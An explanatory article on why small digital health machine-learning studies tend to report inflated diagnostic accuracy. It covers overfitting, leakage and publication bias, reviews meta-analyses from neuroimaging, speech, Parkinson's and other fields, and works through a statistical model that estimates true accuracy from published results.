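# Overoptimism in digital health AI: accuracies reported in meta-analyses compared with later large studies

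## How diagnostic accuracy is measured and why larger studies should not do worse

Overoptimism in medical AI research is the amount by which a reported accuracy exceeds what the same kind of model achieves on new patients from the population it is meant for. The research discussed here is mostly in digital health, where teams train models to recognise or predict illness from brain scans, recorded speech, phone and wearable sensor data, and electronic health records. There are hundreds of these studies, and reviews often find that the small ones report higher accuracies than the large ones. This is unexpected, because a model trained on more examples should do better, or at least no worse.

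The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of these models, divides them into diagnostic models, which estimate whether a person has a condition now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen to that person later. Doctors already use simple versions of both. Examples in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* include the Wells' score, for the risk that a patient has a deep vein thrombosis, and QRISK3, for the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Many models output a probability of this kind. A model that instead labels a person ill or healthy is a classifier, and choosing a cut-off turns any risk model into one.

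### One invented study, from recruitment to print

Suppose a team wants to detect mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, from the way people talk. (*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, by Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), uses a similar imaginary case.) The team recruits 50 people with the diagnosis and 50 healthy people of the same age. Recruiting many more would be hard because collecting each person's data can take hours. In the experiments that Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, each autistic adult's data took 1.5 to 4 hours of staff time and 3.5 to 6 hours of the participant's. A sample of 100 is not unusual in brain imaging either, where Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found a median sample size of 89 across 642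 studies.

Each participant describes a picture aloud for a few minutes. Software then turns the recording into features, which are numbers such as the ratio of different words to total words. According to Berisha and colleagues, speech researchers commonly extract hundreds or thousands of features per person, so our team has far more features than participants.

Given enough numbers, a flexible model can nearly always find some combination that separates one particular group of 50 people from another, even if impairment leaves no trace in speech. Fitting chance features of the data in this way is called overfitting. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* reports that, in 3,401 brain scans, the strongest real link between body mass index and grey matter density explained under 4% of the variation. In samples of 25 people, with no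 check on held-out data, apparent links explained up to 43% of the variation where there was no true link.

The standard defence is a test set, which is data that the team keeps out of training and uses to evaluate the finished model. Our team trains on 70 people and holds back 30, 15 of whom are ill. The model correctly identifies 12 of the 15 ill people, a sensitivity of 80%, and 11 of the 15 healthy people, a specificity of 73%. Its accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, which is 23 out of 30, or 77%.

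Holding back 30 people out of 100 for testing leaves only 70 for training, so many teams use cross-validation instead. They split the dataset into, say, five parts of 20, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Everyone is included in the accuracy measurement, and no model is tested on a person from its own training data.

Our team wants to beat 77%, so it tries other features and other kinds of model, testing each version on the same 30 people. After a dozen versions, one gets 26 right, or 87%. Some of that gain may be real, but some comes from picking the version that happens to suit those 30 people, which is also overfitting, this time to the test set. Berisha and colleagues say this reuse is common practice because data are scarce.

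A related fault is leakage, in which a model is developed with information it would not have when doctors use it on new patients. If our team had chosen its most promising features by looking at all 100 people and then split off the test set, the answers for the 30 people in that set would have shaped the model before the test began. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports that even the earlier version of a research database on machine learning had this fault, because the step that filled in missing values used the whole dataset, including the test cases. Papers differ on where leakage ends and overfitting begins. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts repeated use of a test set as leakage, while *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) treats it as overfitting.

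Suppose a team measures an accuracy of 87% and publishes it in a journal, while another team with a similar idea gets 68% and moves on to a different project without publishing. Studies that find high accuracies are more likely to be published, which is called publication bias. Later, a reviewer carries out a meta-analysis, which collects and summarises the results of all the studies on one question. The reviewer may also use a meta-regression to relate the accuracies to features of the studies, such as their size. The meta-analysis includes the 87% but not the 68%, because nobody outside the second team knows about that result.

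### Accuracy, AUC and the mix of patients

Accuracy is easy to understand, but comparing accuracies can mislead because they depend on the cut-off. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used its estimates for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. With a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of those 434 (sensitivity 95.4%) and cleared 296 of the 460 women with a benign tumour (specificity 64.3%). It was right about 710 women, an accuracy of 79.4%. The estimated probabilities were too low on average, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted them without changing the order of the women from lowest to highest risk. At the same 10% cut-off, accuracy fell to 69.1%.

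The AUC was 0.911 both before and after. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person (here, a woman with a malignant tumour above one with a benign tumour), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It uses only the order of the probabilities, so it needs no cut-off, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend it over accuracy. But it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would miss out on the more extensive surgery, yet the AUC would still be 0.911.

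An AUC of 0.91 and an accuracy of 79% can describe the same model tested on the same group of women. Comparing an AUC from one paper with an accuracy from another therefore can't show whether performance declined.

Accuracy also shifts with the share of ill people in the test set, here written π:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Among the 894 women, π was 49%. If only 10% had had a malignant tumour, and ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen to 67%. At 90%, it would have been 92%. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity don't vary with the proportion of ill patients, but in practice they may, because a clinic with fewer ill patients often has milder cases too. With malignancy at 10%, a rule that clears every woman would be 90% accurate but useless, because it would miss every malignant tumour. Our invented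 team recruited equal numbers of ill and healthy people, a mix that no general practice will have. Some researchers report balanced accuracy, the simple average of sensitivity and specificity, to avoid accuracy's direct dependence on this mix.

### How far luck can move the figure

A test set is a sample of people, and a different 30 people would have given a different accuracy. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this chance error:

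standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of people in the test set, excluding anyone in the training set. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 9.7 percentage points for 20 people, 4.3 for 100 and 1.4 for 1,000. Halving it requires four times as many people. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 points, which at 75% accuracy requires roughly 290 people in the test set. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity are even less precise, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who are ill and specificity only from people who are healthy.

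Varoquaux calls the formula a best case, equivalent to tossing a weighted coin once per person. With 100 tosses, nine results in ten fall within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy. Errors were larger in cross-validation on real brain-imaging data, where about one result in ten was off by 10 points or more. This is partly because scans are not independent of one another and partly because the model changes with the training data. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint et al., 2021) reports accuracies from 35% to 95% in test sets of 20.

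Suppose the true accuracy of the invented team's model is 75%. It would still get 26 or more answers right out of 30 (87% or better) about one time in ten by chance, without any overfitting or leakage. If ten teams ran the same study, each on its own patients, the chance that at least one could report 87% or better would be close to two in three.

Chance error should make about as many small studies overestimate accuracy as underestimate it, so if all of them were published, their average would be close to the true value. Chance can explain why small studies' results vary, but those results would be too high on average only if something also removed the low ones or inflated the figures.

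### The learning curve

If anything, small studies should report slightly lower accuracies than large ones, because a model's true accuracy tends to rise with the size of its training set. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as a model's average performance on new cases, taken over many possible training sets of a given size and plotted against that size. Accuracy typically climbs steeply at first, often following a power law, and then flattens. The level it approaches as the training set grows without bound is called the limiting accuracy. This can be well below 100%, because speech or a scan may not contain enough information to tell the groups apart. Ng and colleagues expect accuracy to rise steadily with sample size in a correctly trained model, while Saidi and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it should not fall.

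Given the learning curve and the standard error, accuracies should vary more among small studies than among large ones and be slightly lower on average. In the published literature on several disorders, however, reported accuracy falls as study size increases.

More training data does not always improve accuracy. Yan and colleagues traced learning curves for about two dozen kinds of model on 72 carefully chosen datasets and found that about 11% of the curves got significantly worse somewhere as the training set grew, though their test could wrongly flag up to 5%. Including curves with the wrong curvature raised the figure to 14%. The rate varied widely by model. It was 3% for random forests and under 6% for linear support vector machines, but 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method whose error peaks when the number of training cases roughly equals the number of features.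 A health study with a few hundred features could easily run into that peak, so one team might well lose accuracy by adding patients. But this seems a weak explanation for a decline across hundreds of studies, because they used different models and different numbers of features, and the peaks would all have to occur at similar sample sizes.

The more serious objection is that larger studies may face a harder task. A learning curve assumes that all the patients come from one population. A team that needs 2,000 patients has to recruit at many hospitals, which use different scanners and diagnose differently, and Varoquaux concedes that this variety might account for some of the fall in accuracy. Few researchers had used the same method to compare single-site and multi-site data. He cites one exception, on autism, where pooling data across sites improved prediction, but this is weak evidence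 either way. Even if the objection is right, the accuracy measured in a small study at one clinic will overstate how well a model performs in general use, where patients are more varied, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Say the invented team's 87% is now in print and somebody wants to know how inflated it is.

One option is to look for a larger study of the same question. Another team records 2,000 people, trains its own model, tests it on 600 of them and gets 76%. The chance error on that figure is under 2 points. But the 11-point difference between the studies also reflects any other differences between them, including the microphones, the model and the severity of the patients' impairment.

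Saidi and colleagues estimate a corrected accuracy without testing new patients. They take all the published accuracies, make assumptions about how overfitting and publication bias have raised them, and work backwards. The result is only as trustworthy as those assumptions. The gap between the published figures and the corrected estimate is therefore calculated from a model of the literature, not measured on patients.

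The original team can also freeze its model and test it on new people. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) distinguishes internal validation, on patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, on patients from another place or time. Test sets and cross-validation within one dataset are internal. If the frozen model gets 70% on a large group in another city, the 17-point drop from 87% can't be due to a change of model, as it could with the other two methods. But the drop still combines the effect of an inflated 87% with the effect of testing different people. Testing new patients from the original clinic would help separate the two. If the frozen model gets 76% on a large number of them, about 11 points of the drop come from the way the team measured its model and about 6 from the move to another city.

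## Reported accuracy against study size in meta-analyses

The simplest check for overoptimism, which needs no new patients, is to plot the accuracy of each study in a meta-analysis against the number of people in it. If the studies were all sound and drew on similar patients, accuracy should stay flat or rise a little as studies get larger, but in several fields it falls.

### From brain scans to speech

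*Single subject prediction of brain disorders in neuroimaging* (2017), an early large review by Arbabshirani and colleagues, covers more than 200 studies that used brain scans to predict who had a disorder. According to a 2021 paper by Berisha and colleagues on high-dimensional health data, accuracy in these studies fell as sample size increased for schizophrenia, mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease, major depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One odd study can't easily explain a pattern across five conditions, but the five results aren't independent, because brain-imaging groups share software and research practices.

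Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, correlated accuracy with sample size across the published studies that used structural MRI, which shows the anatomy of the brain. The correlation was −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first-episode psychosis, where −1 would mean a perfect falling line and 0 no linear trend. The second figure excludes a study by Xiao and colleagues as a clear outlier. That study was among the larger ones and reported 85% accuracy, so including it would have weakened the correlation. Few first-episode studies existed at the time, so a single exclusion has a lot of influence, and −0.41 is the safer number to quote.

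They also drew a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its size and should be symmetrical if no low results are missing. In their plot, accuracy tended to be higher in the small studies (p = 0.013). Kambeitz and colleagues found no such tendency in an earlier meta-analysis of schizophrenia, but they combined structural scans with other kinds of brain imaging.

Vieira and colleagues then trained their own models on data from 956 people at five sites. At each site they combined four kinds of model with three kinds of brain measurement, which gave 60 balanced accuracies ranging from 41% to just over 70%. Only five reached 65%. A team with one site and one method could have obtained one of the two results of 70% and published it in good faith, and the paper would have looked ordinary for this field. When Vieira and colleagues tested those two models at the other sites, the accuracies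 fell to between 49% and 61%.

Accuracy did not fall with sample size in these data, and the smallest site, London, generally did worst. The five sites had 142 to 222 people each, which Vieira and colleagues concede is too narrow a range to show much, but the direction fits a learning curve, in which accuracy rises with sample size.

Reported accuracy also varies with a study's date. Most psychosis studies published up to 2015 reported accuracies between 70% and 100%, while those from 2016 onwards ranged from chance level to 85%. The later studies were often larger, but they also more often recruited at several centres, compared several methods or tested on an independent sample, so sample size is partly a proxy for these differences.

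In 2021, Berisha and colleagues plotted reported accuracy against study size for 51 speech-based classifiers from two reviews. All of the classifiers separate healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment. The larger studies reported lower accuracies, as Vabalas and colleagues had already found in 55 studies of autism. The 2021 plot was mostly an illustration, and the statistical analysis followed in 2022.

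### The slope for speech and dementia

In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues added a third review and fitted a line to accuracy against sample size. The three reviews list 51, 33 and 35 papers, or 77 without duplicates. Not every paper gave a usable accuracy and sample size, so the regression uses 59 classifiers. Some classifiers separate healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, and the others separate healthy people from a mixed group that ranges from people with mild dementia to people who only feel that their memory has got worse. Sample size includes everyone in both the training and test data.

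For Alzheimer's disease the fitted line is:

accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size)

For the mixed group it is 0.09 lower. The slope has a standard error of 0.01. Berisha and colleagues checked whether the slope differed between the two groups and whether the three reviews differed from one another, and dropped both terms when neither was significant.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With a base-10 log, the line predicts 96% accuracy at 30 people and 92% at 300, while with a natural log it predicts 88% and 79%. The standard errors show that the log is natural. The printed t-values imply that the intercept's standard error is about four times the slope's, and in a regression like this one that ratio is close to the typical logged sample size. A logged value of four means about 55 people with a natural log and 10,000 with a base-10 log, but the plotted studies only range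 from about 10 to 1,000 people.

The log is therefore natural, and the predicted accuracy is about 9 points lower for a study of 300 people than for a study of 30. For the mixed group, the prediction is 79% with 30 people and 70% with 300. Each doubling of the sample lowers the predicted accuracy by just under 3 points. Allowing for the standard error, the drop from 30 to 300 people could be from about 4 to 14 points.

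The printed p-value for the slope, below 0.0001, doesn't match the t of −3.61, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007 with 59 classifiers. The slope is clearly different from zero either way, but the slope and its standard error are better figures to quote than the p-value.

A bigger worry is that when a paper reported several models, Berisha and colleagues used the accuracy of the best one. This raises the whole line, and raises it more for small studies. Suppose every paper tests five models that are all truly right 80% of the time, with independent chance errors. On average, the best of the five will score 8 or 9 points too high with 30 people, and under 3 points too high with 300. The real effect must be smaller, because models in the same paper share participants and so their errors overlap. Still, some of the 9-point drop may come from this rule. One argument for the rule is that the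 best model's accuracy is usually the figure a paper advertises and readers remember.

Berisha and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting and publication bias. If mostly the lucky results are published, readers see only the upper edge of the scatter around the learning curve, and that edge falls as studies get larger.

If the true accuracy were 75% at every sample size, chance errors followed the standard formula, and teams published only the top tenth of their results, the average published accuracy would be about 89% with 30 people and 79% with 300. That almost exactly matches the fitted line for Alzheimer's disease, but hiding nine results in ten is a lot of selection. However, Varoquaux found larger cross-validation errors on real brain scans than the formula predicts, and with errors of that size, publishing the top three in ten would produce the same drop. Overfitting would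 further reduce the selection needed. These calculations don't confirm that selection explains the drop, because accuracy could fall in the same way if patients were steadily harder to classify as studies got larger.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026 that report a fall

The largest recent collection, *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026), reviewed 264 studies on recognising Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, handwriting, gait, brain waves, scans and other data. Among the 252 that gave an accuracy, the median for each study's best model was 95.3%. Pinto Neto and Pinho couldn't read all 2,046 candidate papers, so they favoured the most cited ones for each kind of data. This seems to have biased the accuracies little, since the median accuracy given in the abstracts was 95.8% for the papers they left out and 96.7% for the ones they chose.

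Pinto Neto and Pinho had both an accuracy and a proper count of people for 209 studies. Accuracy tended to fall as sample size rose, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.22) and varied with the kind of data. It was −0.39 for brain waves and +0.18 for brain scans, where larger studies reported slightly higher accuracy. In Arbabshirani and colleagues' older and much larger set of brain-scan studies, on other disorders, accuracy fell as sample size rose. When Pinto Neto and Pinho compared studies only with others that used the same kind of data, the overall correlation shrank to −0.14. A weak association with size remained in a model that also included how each study tested its classifier and what sort of dataset it used, but all these features together explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy.

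The correlation between study size and reported accuracy was −0.38 among studies that used cross-validation and −0.01 among those that held back a single test set. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Pinto Neto and Pinho say this is what one would expect if cross-validation in small samples inflates accuracy.

The flat line in studies with a single test set counts against publication bias as the main cause. A single held-back test set contains only a fraction of the participants, so its chance error is larger than that of cross-validation on the same people. If teams were publishing their lucky results, accuracy should fall with study size at least as steeply in these studies as in those that use cross-validation. The pattern fits better with a problem in how researchers use cross-validation, such as tuning a model on the same splits that they then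 report. But these are different studies by different teams, and a flaw can also produce a flat line. If recordings from the same person are in both the training and the test data, accuracy will be close to 100% whatever the sample size. Pinto Neto and Pinho treat the pattern as one indicator among several, which seems about right.

Only 20 of the 264 studies tested a model on data from a different cohort, site or dataset, and only ten of those gave comparable internal and external figures. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. Six of the ten reported accuracy, with changes ranging from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 1.8. Three reported AUC, which fell by 0.07 to 0.20. In the tenth, balanced accuracy dropped from about 82% to between 38% and 65%. But one brain-wave model went from 99.7% to 99.9%, and a model that combined several kinds of data scored 97.5% in development and about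 96% on each of two outside datasets. Pinto Neto and Pinho don't calculate a typical loss, and these ten comparisons can't establish one because they are few and come from teams that chose to run and report them.

The other recent reviews are much smaller. *Predictive Modeling of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Using Machine Learning* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined 64 models that mostly use hospital records to predict this syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Accuracy was lower in studies with more than 1,000 patients (meta-regression coefficient −1.384).

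Regressions of this type normally use the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio. This ratio is the odds that a model flags an ill person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a ratio of 81. A coefficient of −1.384 divides that ratio by four, to about 20, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 82%.

The same regression gave studies with external validation a higher accuracy (coefficient 0.879), which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that external validation improves performance. Their list of studies suggests that the coefficient instead reflects the overlap between external validation and study size. Seven of the nine studies with more than 1,000 patients had external validation, compared with one of the eight smaller ones, so the regression can hardly separate the two effects. It gave large size a large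 negative coefficient and external validation a positive one, and these mostly cancel for a typical large study, which has both features. The model with 90% accuracy would then drop to about 87%. The 64 models also come from only 17 studies, and many share the same patients, so the p-value (below 0.001) overstates the strength of the evidence.

Liang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, ran a similar regression on 14 studies of gestational diabetes, which first appears during pregnancy. Their coefficient for studies with more than 1,000 women was −2.535. Taken at face value, that would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 72%. But only five of the 14 studies had 1,000 women or fewer, and the regression included six features of the studies. Using six predictors for 14 data points is the same problem,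 on a smaller scale, as using hundreds of speech features for 50 patients. Their funnel plot, which doesn't have that problem, also showed that small studies tended to report high accuracy (p = 0.03).

The tuberculosis review is the weakest of the four. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies and reported that those with up to 1,000 participants had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than the larger ones. But in its subgroup results, the small studies had lower sensitivity (90% against 93%) and lower specificity (88% against 92%). The "large" group also includes studies of only 71 and 74 people, which recorded 6,476 and 1,564 coughs respectively. The grouping only makes sense if the review counted coughs instead of people, so the comparison can't show how accuracy changes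 with the number of patients.

### Reviews that found no fall

In *The Machine Learning Models in Major Cardiovascular Adverse Events Prediction*, Ma, Li and Wu (2025) reviewed ten studies that use coronary CT angiography, a scan of the arteries that supply the heart, to predict or detect heart attacks, narrowed arteries and related problems. Sample size, year of publication and learning algorithm had no significant effect on accuracy. They also found no significant evidence of publication bias (p = 0.80 for results on training data and 0.63 for results on test data).

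The accuracies also look believable. The pooled AUC was 0.80 on test data and 0.79 on training data, whereas badly overfitted models would do much better on training data. The two pools contain partly different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is more reassuring than a median accuracy of 95%.

Ma and colleagues excluded results with a diagnostic odds ratio below 1, meaning models that did worse than guessing, because they were not considering negative results. They name one such model, with an AUC of 0.54. Excluding poor results biases a review in the same way that publication bias distorts the literature. It could hide a fall in accuracy with study size if the excluded results came from large studies, or create one if they came from small studies.

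*The value of artificial intelligence in ultrasound imaging for predicting molecular subtypes* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies covering 13,615 women with breast cancer. The models use ultrasound images to predict a tumour's molecular subtype, which helps doctors choose a treatment. Adding the logarithm of sample size to the meta-regression did not explain significantly more of the variation between studies (p = 0.466).

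Accuracy does not fall steadily with study size in Cheng and colleagues' meta-analysis. Sensitivity was 84% in studies with fewer than 100 patients, 86% in those with 100 to 400, and 94% in the four largest. Specificity in the same groups was 88%, 78% and 81%, so the average of the two goes from 86% to 82% and back up to about 88%. The rise in sensitivity would be expected if models improve with more training data. The type of algorithm mattered far more than size. It accounted for about half of the differences between studies, and the group labelled deep learning performed best. However, Cheng and colleagues list the figures for three of the 16 studies as coming from the training set, where a model can look good at any sample size.

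Neither of these reviews was large enough to reliably detect a modest fall in accuracy with study size. With 16 studies, a correlation must reach about 0.5 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with ten studies it must reach 0.63. The correlation of −0.22 in the Parkinson's studies would not have been significant in either review. Detecting a correlation that weak four times out of five takes about 160 studies. The finding of "no significant effect" is therefore compatible with either no fall or a fall like those seen elsewhere.

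In a review of 14 or 17 studies, only a large coefficient can reach significance, so those that do will tend to be too large, just as small studies tend to overestimate accuracy. The coefficients for lung failure and gestational diabetes are therefore poor guides to the size of the effect, and most of the evidence comes from the brain-scan, speech and Parkinson's collections.

### Do larger studies have harder patients?

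Even a real decline in reported accuracy with study size doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Like Varoquaux, Vieira and colleagues suggest that larger samples may be more varied, and they add that researchers often loosen their entry criteria to recruit them. Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for their result, overfitting in small single-centre datasets and greater variation among the women in large multicentre ones, without choosing between them.

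The rival explanation could account for the whole effect in speech. Suppose a model gives everyone a score, and the scores of ill and healthy people form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Accuracy falls from 88% to 79% if the distance between the two averages shrinks by about 30%. That is a big difference between studies, but testing people with mild rather than moderate dementia could plausibly produce it.

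Comparing how ill the patients were in small and large studies would test this directly, but reviewers mostly can't do that. Pinto Neto and Pinho planned to record the stage of disease in each study but did not get usable data, and 161 of their 264 studies didn't even state how patients were diagnosed.

In the Parkinson's review, accuracy fell with study size only in studies that used cross-validation, not in those with a single test set. If harder patients in larger studies fully explained the fall, it should appear with either testing method. This is the best indirect evidence against that explanation, but it applies only to Parkinson's and is not decisive, since the studies with a single test set may have differed in other ways. Study size also remained important in the gestational diabetes regression, which included whether a study was multicentre, but with only 14 studies this is very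 weak evidence.

Pinto Neto and Pinho warn more generally that each point in all these plots is a published study, and studies differ in their data, testing method and task difficulty, all of which can change with size. They therefore decline to attribute the lower accuracy to sample size. Vieira and colleagues' dates illustrate the problem. If the field became more careful after 2015 and also recruited more people, the plot would slope downwards even if size itself had no effect.

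These explanations aren't exclusive, and probably several are true at once. The slope alone can't divide the drop between them.

### The case against pooling AUCs

Most of these reviews also report a pooled figure, a single sensitivity or AUC for the whole field. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026), an article in European Heart Journal - Digital Health, argues that such figures are usually meaningless. Pooling makes sense when several groups have tested the same model on different samples, because their results all estimate the same quantity. Reviews of machine learning typically combine models that differ in training data, design and testing method, so there is no "true AUC" for an average to estimate.

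Another problem is that AUC depends on who is in the test set. For example, a model might score severely ill patients two standard deviations above healthy people on average, and mildly ill patients one above. If the scores are normally distributed, its AUC will be 0.92 in a hospital that sees only severe cases and 0.76 in a clinic that sees only mild ones. The average, 0.84, is right only for a place that sees the two in equal numbers. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the chosen cut-off, and reviews often weight them by the size of the test set, so one very large study can outweigh the others.

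The review of lung failure is a severe example of this problem. Yang and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 66% and a pooled specificity of 50% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Flagging two in three people at random would do nearly as well. Yet they rank the method first because its pooled AUC, 0.82, is the highest in the review. These figures can't all describe one model. A few very large studies probably dominate the pooled sensitivity and specificity but have less influence on the pooled AUC.

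The gestational diabetes review has a similar oddity. Liang and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 78% and calculate that a new study could expect a sensitivity between 47% and 109%. They attribute the impossible upper end to converting back from a logit scale, but that conversion can't produce a number above 100%. A hospital can learn almost nothing from the pooled figure if its own sensitivity might be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

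The objection goes a little too far. Many meta-analyses use random-effects methods, which assume a spread of true values rather than a single one, and estimate its centre and width. A pooled AUC can then fairly describe what a set of papers reported. It can't forecast how any particular model will perform, because a patient will be assessed by a single model rather than the average of 64. If the published figures are inflated, pooling them also produces an inflated figure that looks more precise.

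This criticism applies only partly to a plot of accuracy against sample size, because the plot doesn't require the studies to share a true value. It does require the other differences between studies to be unrelated to size, which is less plausible when the models are unlike. As an alternative to pooling, *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* recommends describing the studies in detail and giving summary figures only within groups of comparable ones. Pinto Neto and Pinho took a similar approach. They chose not to pool their accuracies, and when they compared similar studies with each other, the correlation with sample size shrank by about a third.

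## A statistical model that estimates true accuracy from published results

Saidi and colleagues (*Patterns*, 2025) try to use the published figures to estimate the true accuracies, which a falling line doesn't reveal. Their method starts with an equation for the accuracy a team measures and a rule for whether the team publishes it. A computer then searches for the learning curve that would produce something close to the published results once overfitting, luck and selective publication are included.

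### The equation and the publication rule

Before anyone decides whether to publish, a study of n people yields this accuracy:

measured accuracy = A + αn^β + ζn^(−0.5) + noise

The first two terms are the learning curve. A is the limiting accuracy. α is negative, so αn^β is the shortfall from training on too few people, and β, also negative, sets how fast that shortfall shrinks as n grows. Doubling the sample size halves the shortfall if β is −1 and reduces it by about 30% if β is −0.5.

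The third term represents overfitting to the test set, and ζ sets its size. The exponent of −0.5 comes from theoretical work on repeated use of the same test set. After t uses, the inflation can reach roughly √(t/n), so for the same t, a study four times as large has half the inflation. Using one ζ for the whole field amounts to assuming that teams with 1,000 participants tune their models as much as teams with 50.

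The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of c1·n^(−0.5), where c1 sets the scale. Like the standard error of a test set, this standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n.

In the model, a team publishes its study only if the accuracy reaches a threshold, γn, which depends on the study's size, n. Saidi and colleagues assume that the threshold falls as studies get larger, because large studies are more reliable and researchers are keener to publish them.

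At any given sample size, the published accuracies are therefore the part of a bell curve above a cut-off, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution. Write m for the average before selection, which is A + αn^β + ζn^(−0.5), and s for the standard deviation of the noise. The threshold then lies z = (γn − m)/s standard deviations above that average, and:

published mean = m + sψ, where ψ = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

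Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of results above the threshold. ψ is close to zero when the threshold is far below the average, about 0.8 when the two are equal, and larger when the threshold is above the average. Because the formula multiplies ψ by s, equally strict selection adds about 4.5 times as many points to a study of 50 people as to one of 1,000.

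Selection also narrows the spread, since the low results are missing:

published variance = s² × (1 + zψ − ψ²)

### A worked example

In their first simulation, Saidi and colleagues use A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c1 = 0.50. With 50 people, the shortfall is 1.24 × 50^(−0.76), or 0.063, so the true accuracy is about 0.717. Overfitting adds 0.45/√50, or 0.064, which brings the average accuracy before selection to 0.780. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.50/√50, or 0.071.

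Now suppose, for illustration, that teams studying 50 people publish only accuracies of at least 80%, while teams studying 1,000 people publish any accuracy of at least 70%. For the small studies, z is 0.28 and ψ is 0.98, so selection adds another 0.070 and the published mean is 0.85. The table shows the same steps for both study sizes, with each entry rounded separately.

| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
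|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Added by overfitting | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Average before selection | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Threshold for publication | 80% | 70% |
| Share of studies published | 39% | almost 100% |
| Added by selection | 7.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Published mean | 85.0% | 78.8% |

Published accuracy falls from 85% in the small studies to 79% in the large ones, even though the models' true accuracy rises from 72% to 77%. The published figure overstates true accuracy by about 13 percentage points in the small studies and by less than 2 in the large ones.

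Overfitting accounts for nearly half of the 13 points, but it doesn't cause published accuracy to fall as studies get larger. Before selection, average accuracy is 78.0% in small studies and 78.8% in large ones, because the extra overfitting in small studies almost offsets their poorer training. The fall comes entirely from selection, and much of it from the choice of thresholds. If the threshold for small studies were 70%, the same as for large ones, their published mean would be about 80% and the line would be nearly flat. If it were 80% for both, the mean for large studies would be about 81% and the line would still fall, but nearly four in five large studies would have to go unpublished, which is hard to believe of projects that took years to recruit for.

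Overfitting has a larger effect with other parameter values. In the second parameter set (A = 0.75, α = −0.75, β = −0.57, ζ = 0.85, c1 = 0.40), average accuracy before selection already drops from 79% with 50 people to 76% with 1,000. Either overfitting or selection can therefore make accuracy fall as sample size grows, so fitting the model involves estimating how much each contributed.

### Fitting the model to a real literature

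For a real literature, nobody knows the five parameters or the thresholds. Saidi and colleagues look for parameters that make the model's mean and variance for published accuracy match those of the accuracies reported at each sample size in the meta-analysis. They square the mismatches and sum them separately for the means and the variances.

They search only values from 0.5 to 1 for A, −2 to −0.5 for α, −1 to 0 for β, 0 to 1 for ζ, and up to 0.5 for c1. Because α cannot exceed −0.5, the estimated learning curve cannot fall as sample size grows, whatever the data. The rising curves in the paper's plots are therefore not evidence that accuracy rises with sample size in these fields.

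The cap of 0.5 on c1 looks too low for many studies. The standard-error formula gives at most 0.5 if every participant counts towards the measured accuracy, as in cross-validation. But if a team holds back 30% of its participants as a test set, and its model has a true accuracy of 75%, c1 is about 0.79. With the cap in place, the fit has to attribute some of the effect of chance on that team's measured accuracy to something else.

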